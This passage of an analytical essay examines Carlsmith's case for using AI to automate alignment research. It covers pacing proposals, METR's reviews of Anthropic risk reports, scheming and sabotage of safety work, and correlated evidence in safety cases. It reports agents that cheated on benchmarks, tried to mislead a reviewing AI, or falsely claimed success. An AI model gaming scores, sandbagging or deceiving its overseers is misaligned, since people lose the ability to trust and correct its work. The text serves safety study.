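The sweet spot could fail to help for several reasons that are easy to confuse. First, it may not exist, which would mean that *D* is no higher than *U*, and Carlsmith notes that it could even be lower. People would then need better countermeasures to create a sweet spot. One reason to fear this comes from a commenter who expects alignment to require genius-level breakthroughs, which would push *U* up toward *D*. Second, the sweet spot may exist but be too narrow for the speed at which the frontier moves, and slowing down would then help directly. Third, people might have plenty of time in the sweet spot but be unable to elicit good safety work. Extra time would then be of little use unless they learned how to.

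Finally, people might not be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot, a worry Carlsmith credits to Catherine Brewer. This would make the other problems harder to deal with, because a developer that doesn't know where *D* is cannot deliberately stop short of it.

### Are current models in the sweet spot?

The evidence on the first condition is mixed. AIs already speed up a lot of research, but the best model on the TASTE benchmark was mediocre at judging safety proposals. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5 that included 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An AI could radically improve safety without meeting that standard, so the result doesn't put Mythos 5 outside the sweet spot. METR also could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities,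 because the tasks were not hard enough.

The most useful evidence on the second condition is METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capability, rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

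This fits the second condition, since AIs too weak to take over do not have the option. But this reassurance will not last as models improve, and the countermeasures needed to replace it look weak. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public report.

The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on its models' motives. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. A developer whose model is clearly in the sweet spot should be able to make a much stronger claim, because the second condition has to hold whatever the model wants. Anthropic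 also acknowledges that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. According to a blogger's reading in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Two further METR publications suggest that the zone is hard to recognize. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Even for people who could see that evidence, much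 of it had several plausible interpretations.

The leading models of mid-2026 were therefore probably near the lower edge of the sweet spot, with some abilities inside it and others still below it. Nobody has shown how far away the upper edge is.

### Can anybody stay there?

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. They warned that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. This request is close to what Carlsmith means by building the brakes, though it does not yet commit anyone to using them.

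Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for slowing down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". His reasoning resembles Carlsmith's case for concentrating restraint where it is most useful.

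Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company would legally have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

Forecasters have estimated what these measures would gain. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the same group's takeoff model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

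| Measure | Delay according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining one model six weeks later | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | 37 days |
| Legal waiting period | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

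The six-week postponement gains little time because other research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates its effect. The waiting periods gain more because they apply to one model after another, but a company can still do research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these measures gain far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might add.

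Still, the waiting period suits the sweet spot well in one respect, because Amodei describes it as forbidding only work on capabilities. A company could therefore spend those months using its best model for safety research. The safety loop would then have better AI labor than the capabilities loop, at least for a while. For this to work, somebody would have to tell the two kinds of research apart and pay for the safety work.

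A larger shift of resources might provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power away from capabilities research and disclose how they use it, with auditors checking the figures. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the total, while other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

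Whether companies can be trusted to brake is a separate problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Carlsmith's skepticism about promises to brake applies here too. Anthropic's voluntary steps are evidence that it is willing to accept some delay, but the delays so far have been too small to show much about what it would do if stopping required a large sacrifice.

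Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead, whereas Amodei appears to think that domestic measures could be enough. The case for starting with domestic measures doesn't depend on which of them is right. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that domestic limits would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

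## Can alignment research done by AIs be trusted?

Two of the core objections Carlsmith lists in his fourth essay concern the quality of the safety research that AIs would do. One is evaluation failure, in which people cannot tell good safety work from bad. The other is differential sabotage, in which AIs deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks. They might corrupt their results or "sandbag" by holding back good research they could have done.

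Evaluation failure can happen even when the AI isn't hostile. If a company rewards an AI for research reports that its reviewers like, the AI may learn to appeal to the reviewers' biases (sycophancy) or to cheat on the tests they use (reward hacking), without any plan to gain power. It may also do honest work that the reviewers don't know how to judge. Sabotage requires much more of the AI. It must have a long-term goal that good safety research would obstruct, and the skill to hide that goal.

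Whether an AI is scheming affects how closely people have to check its work. A code review that catches honest mistakes may miss bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. It also affects whether companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. AIs that cheat on coding tasks slow down capabilities research too, so companies want to stop them, and the fix may also help with alignment research. A scheming AI could do excellent commercial work and sabotage only the safety research, so its developer would see no drop in revenue that might reveal the problem.

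### The alignment MVP

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the fifth essay of the series, Carlsmith first aims for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such AI would be well short of superintelligence. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, he calls it an "alignment MVP", after the software term "minimum viable product".

Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is an easier target than an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could do expert-level alignment research, so it would itself count as an MVP. Building an MVP therefore can't be harder, and it is probably easier, because a much weaker AI would do. Humans might manage to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided, and if they could, they could also build the MVP first and finish sooner with its help.

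The argument doesn't establish how much easier the MVP is. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own, so he doubts that nearly all the difficulty of alignment lies in reaching the MVP. But the harder those later problems are, the less certain it is that an expert-level AI could solve them, and he accepts that such AIs might fail however much research they do.

An alignment MVP also doesn't have to replace human researchers. People could let the AIs do research without waiting for approval, review it as it comes out and step in when they find a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the later stage when humans no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the work.

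### Ways of checking the work

People can judge research by its content or by the process that produced it, which Carlsmith calls output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can work through its claims or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgments mix the two methods. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get things right, but they have less reason to believe this of an AI, so they need to examine its output more carefully.

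AIs can help with that examination, for example by breaking a question into smaller ones or by debating each other in front of a human judge. Researchers call such techniques scalable oversight. Carlsmith doubts that these techniques would let a large team of average online workers evaluate new string theory. But an alignment MVP only requires people to recognize research at the level of the best human experts, which should be substantially easier than judging superhuman work.

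On the process side, people can study how an AI's behavior carries over from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. For example, if they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result is evidence about how the AI will do on level 3, unless it behaves well only when it expects to be graded. Tools for reading an AI's internal workings could help rule that out.

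How well all this works depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

- In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a precise measurement, such as a model's rate of sycophancy.
- In "normal science", they judge experiments, interpretations and mathematics. The judgments are fuzzier, but humans have a good record of making them.
- In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to settle the matter and can only think and argue, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting. Disagreements there often last.

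These categories describe how people check a result, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Much alignment research is also experimental, and experiments on AI models run at computer speed. Work on overall safety strategies, or on approaches that nobody can test yet, is conceptual.

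Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using a lot of it to learn how to check conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether readers who missed them at first can find them with AI help. The plan isn't circular, because developers can automate a kind of research without doing much of it themselves, just as a company can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics. It does assume that methods that find planted mistakes will also find mistakes nobody knows about.

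### If the AIs might be scheming

Carlsmith sees three ways to get safe alignment research despite the possibility of scheming. The AIs may not be schemers by default, developers may be able to detect or prevent scheming, or people may be able to extract good work from schemers while blocking their other ways to cause harm. He finds the last option frightening and thinks people should first look for another plan, such as capability restraint. If anyone tries it, he wants it to be a temporary step toward AIs that aren't scheming.

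In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He also thought it plausible that the first AIs able to do expert-level alignment research would resemble those models if they arrived soon. Such research might not require an AI with long-term goals, because each AI could work on a narrow task. Developers can also test the models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed methods for testing whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI lab.

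Sabotage is also harder in empirical work. In a footnote, Carlsmith asks whether a team of Einsteins could have led physicists to accept false theories if the physicists had been watching for it. He expects people to disagree about the answer, but he thinks experiments and formal proofs limit the options for sabotage much more than verbal argument does. He adds that shortages of time, data and effort worry him more directly than sabotage does. If he is right, evaluation failure deserves at least as much attention as scheming.

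### The AI Security Institute's objection

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, also from the UK AI Security Institute, set sabotage aside and argue that a plan like Carlsmith's could still end in catastrophe. They imagine a series of AI agents. Agent *N* works with human researchers on the safety of its successor, and together they produce an overall safety assessment:

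P(agent *N* + 1 is not scheming, given the evidence).

If the figure is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next agent. The authors fear the figure could look reassuring but be badly wrong.

Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a model's results on an honesty test imply about an AI with real power. Researchers can't safely observe the behavior that matters, so they have to rely on stand-ins. Humans have made bad mistakes of this kind before, as when 19th-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, that a "luminiferous aether" carried light. An AI that learns from flawed human judgments will tend to repeat their flaws.

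Carlsmith would accept most of this for conceptual research. But Bowkis and colleagues find that routine-looking experiments involve the same kind of judgment, such as in choosing which behaviors to test for, so his distinction between conceptual and empirical research is less reliable than it looks.

The next premise is that the evidence will be correlated. Imagine that an AI is as likely as not to be scheming, and that ten studies all clear it. Each study always clears a harmless AI and clears a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming AI would pass all ten only once in 1,024 tries, and the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now let all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, in which case they would clear any AI at all. A scheming AI then passes with probability

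0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that this one is scheming is 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9 percent. That is more than 90 times the first estimate, although nobody made a mistake in any individual study. AI researchers with the same weights and training data would be especially likely to share an assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues then argue that the errors left in AI research will be unusually hard to spot. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the judges miss. Some will also look unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more to read. Current models give some grounds for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29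 percent of samples. But people caught those cases, so the figures show a tendency to mislead and don't measure how many errors go unnoticed. Human scientists also have an incentive to please reviewers, and nobody has measured how much worse the problem is with AIs.

The last premise is that people have no safe way to learn from a wrong verdict. Physicists gave up the aether because of later experiments and theory. But if an overconfident assessment leads a company to deploy an AI that takes over, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. This premise is strongest in the spicy zone. In the sweet spot, people can survive a wrong verdict and may learn from it. They would learn much less from an AI that behaved well until it had a real chance to take over, and no amount of practice there would directly test the decision to leave the sweet spot.

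The argument is a minor objection to automating experiments but a serious one to the step from a large body of experiments to a verdict that people can trust. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case for an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence, but he is cautiously optimistic that this won't take major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think some of the worst undetected errors would occur when the evidence is combined.

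They also see problems with both tools he would use to check conceptual work. Debate and similar methods break a question into parts, but have no good way of recombining parts whose uncertainties are correlated. Studies of generalization can't directly confirm that good performance has carried over to tasks nobody can grade. Carlsmith's partial answer is that empirical knowledge often supports predictions about untested cases. For example, before he hands his acquaintance Bob a knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. That is fair, but people have a lifetime of experience with other humans and very little with advanced AIs.

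### Nine agents and one number

In April 2026, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program tested automated research on a problem with a clear score. In "weak-to-strong supervision", a weak model teaches a stronger one, as humans might one day have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

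PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best score − teacher's score),

where the best score is what the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher scored 60 and the student could reach 80, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of 64.6, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and did worse, which supports the worry that AI-generated research will be correlated.

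The 0.97 overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit unlimited attempts against the test data. Some of them cheated, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

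Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the 0.97 method, though it suggests that a method discovered on small models may not work on a large one.

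### Agents against ten known failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in small models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. A method's score on each of three to five benchmarks was how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, as a fraction. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark got zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

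The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all the tests where another AI probed the model in conversation. This is good evidence of real improvement, but the methods didn't eliminate the failures. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full setup closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

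The comparison with humans is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and together they contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and luck inflated the score of the agents' best method because it was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving the humans the same tools and number of attempts would be more informative.

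They excluded 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In most cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. The true rate could be higher, because the cases were confirmed by another copy of Opus 4.8, which may share the blind spots of the agents it was checking.

In a further test that went beyond small models, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. About 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This resembles the safety loop on a small scale. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

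Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that AIs can already do useful alignment research when people supply a good measurement. They are much weaker evidence about hard-to-check work, because humans had already done the hardest-to-check part, deciding what to measure. That choice matters a great deal, since the August agents' gains didn't generalize when they optimized a single benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's website, omits the essential qualification "well-characterized" from its title. The results support the first half of Carlsmith's plan, but the second half remains almost untested.

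### Complacency and harmful delegation

Success on measurable problems could cause trouble. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes how a handover to AIs of roughly human ability might seem fine at first, so people could easily become complacent just as errors become more serious. Carlsmith shares the concern. He thinks talk of "passing the buck" to AIs can hide how much work humans still have to do, especially before automation, and he wants detailed plans for delegating responsibly.

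Harmful delegation is a separate risk that remains even if people stay alert and the AIs behave broadly as intended. People who hand research over to AIs may come to depend on them and lose their own understanding of the problem, which would make it harder to keep control later. Carlsmith worries about this "a bit", but thinks the direct safety benefits probably outweigh this risk if the AIs really are behaving well.

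People need to understand the research to know whether that condition holds. The August agents did about as well without a human idea to start from as with one, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid each human. A company could easily conclude that it needs fewer human researchers, and then find that it has too few people able to catch the AIs' mistakes.

Chen and colleagues sensibly had each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that a person could follow what it had tried. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test of whether this kind of human review works. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. A company that repeated the test as it automated more of its research could see whether its reviewers were getting worse.
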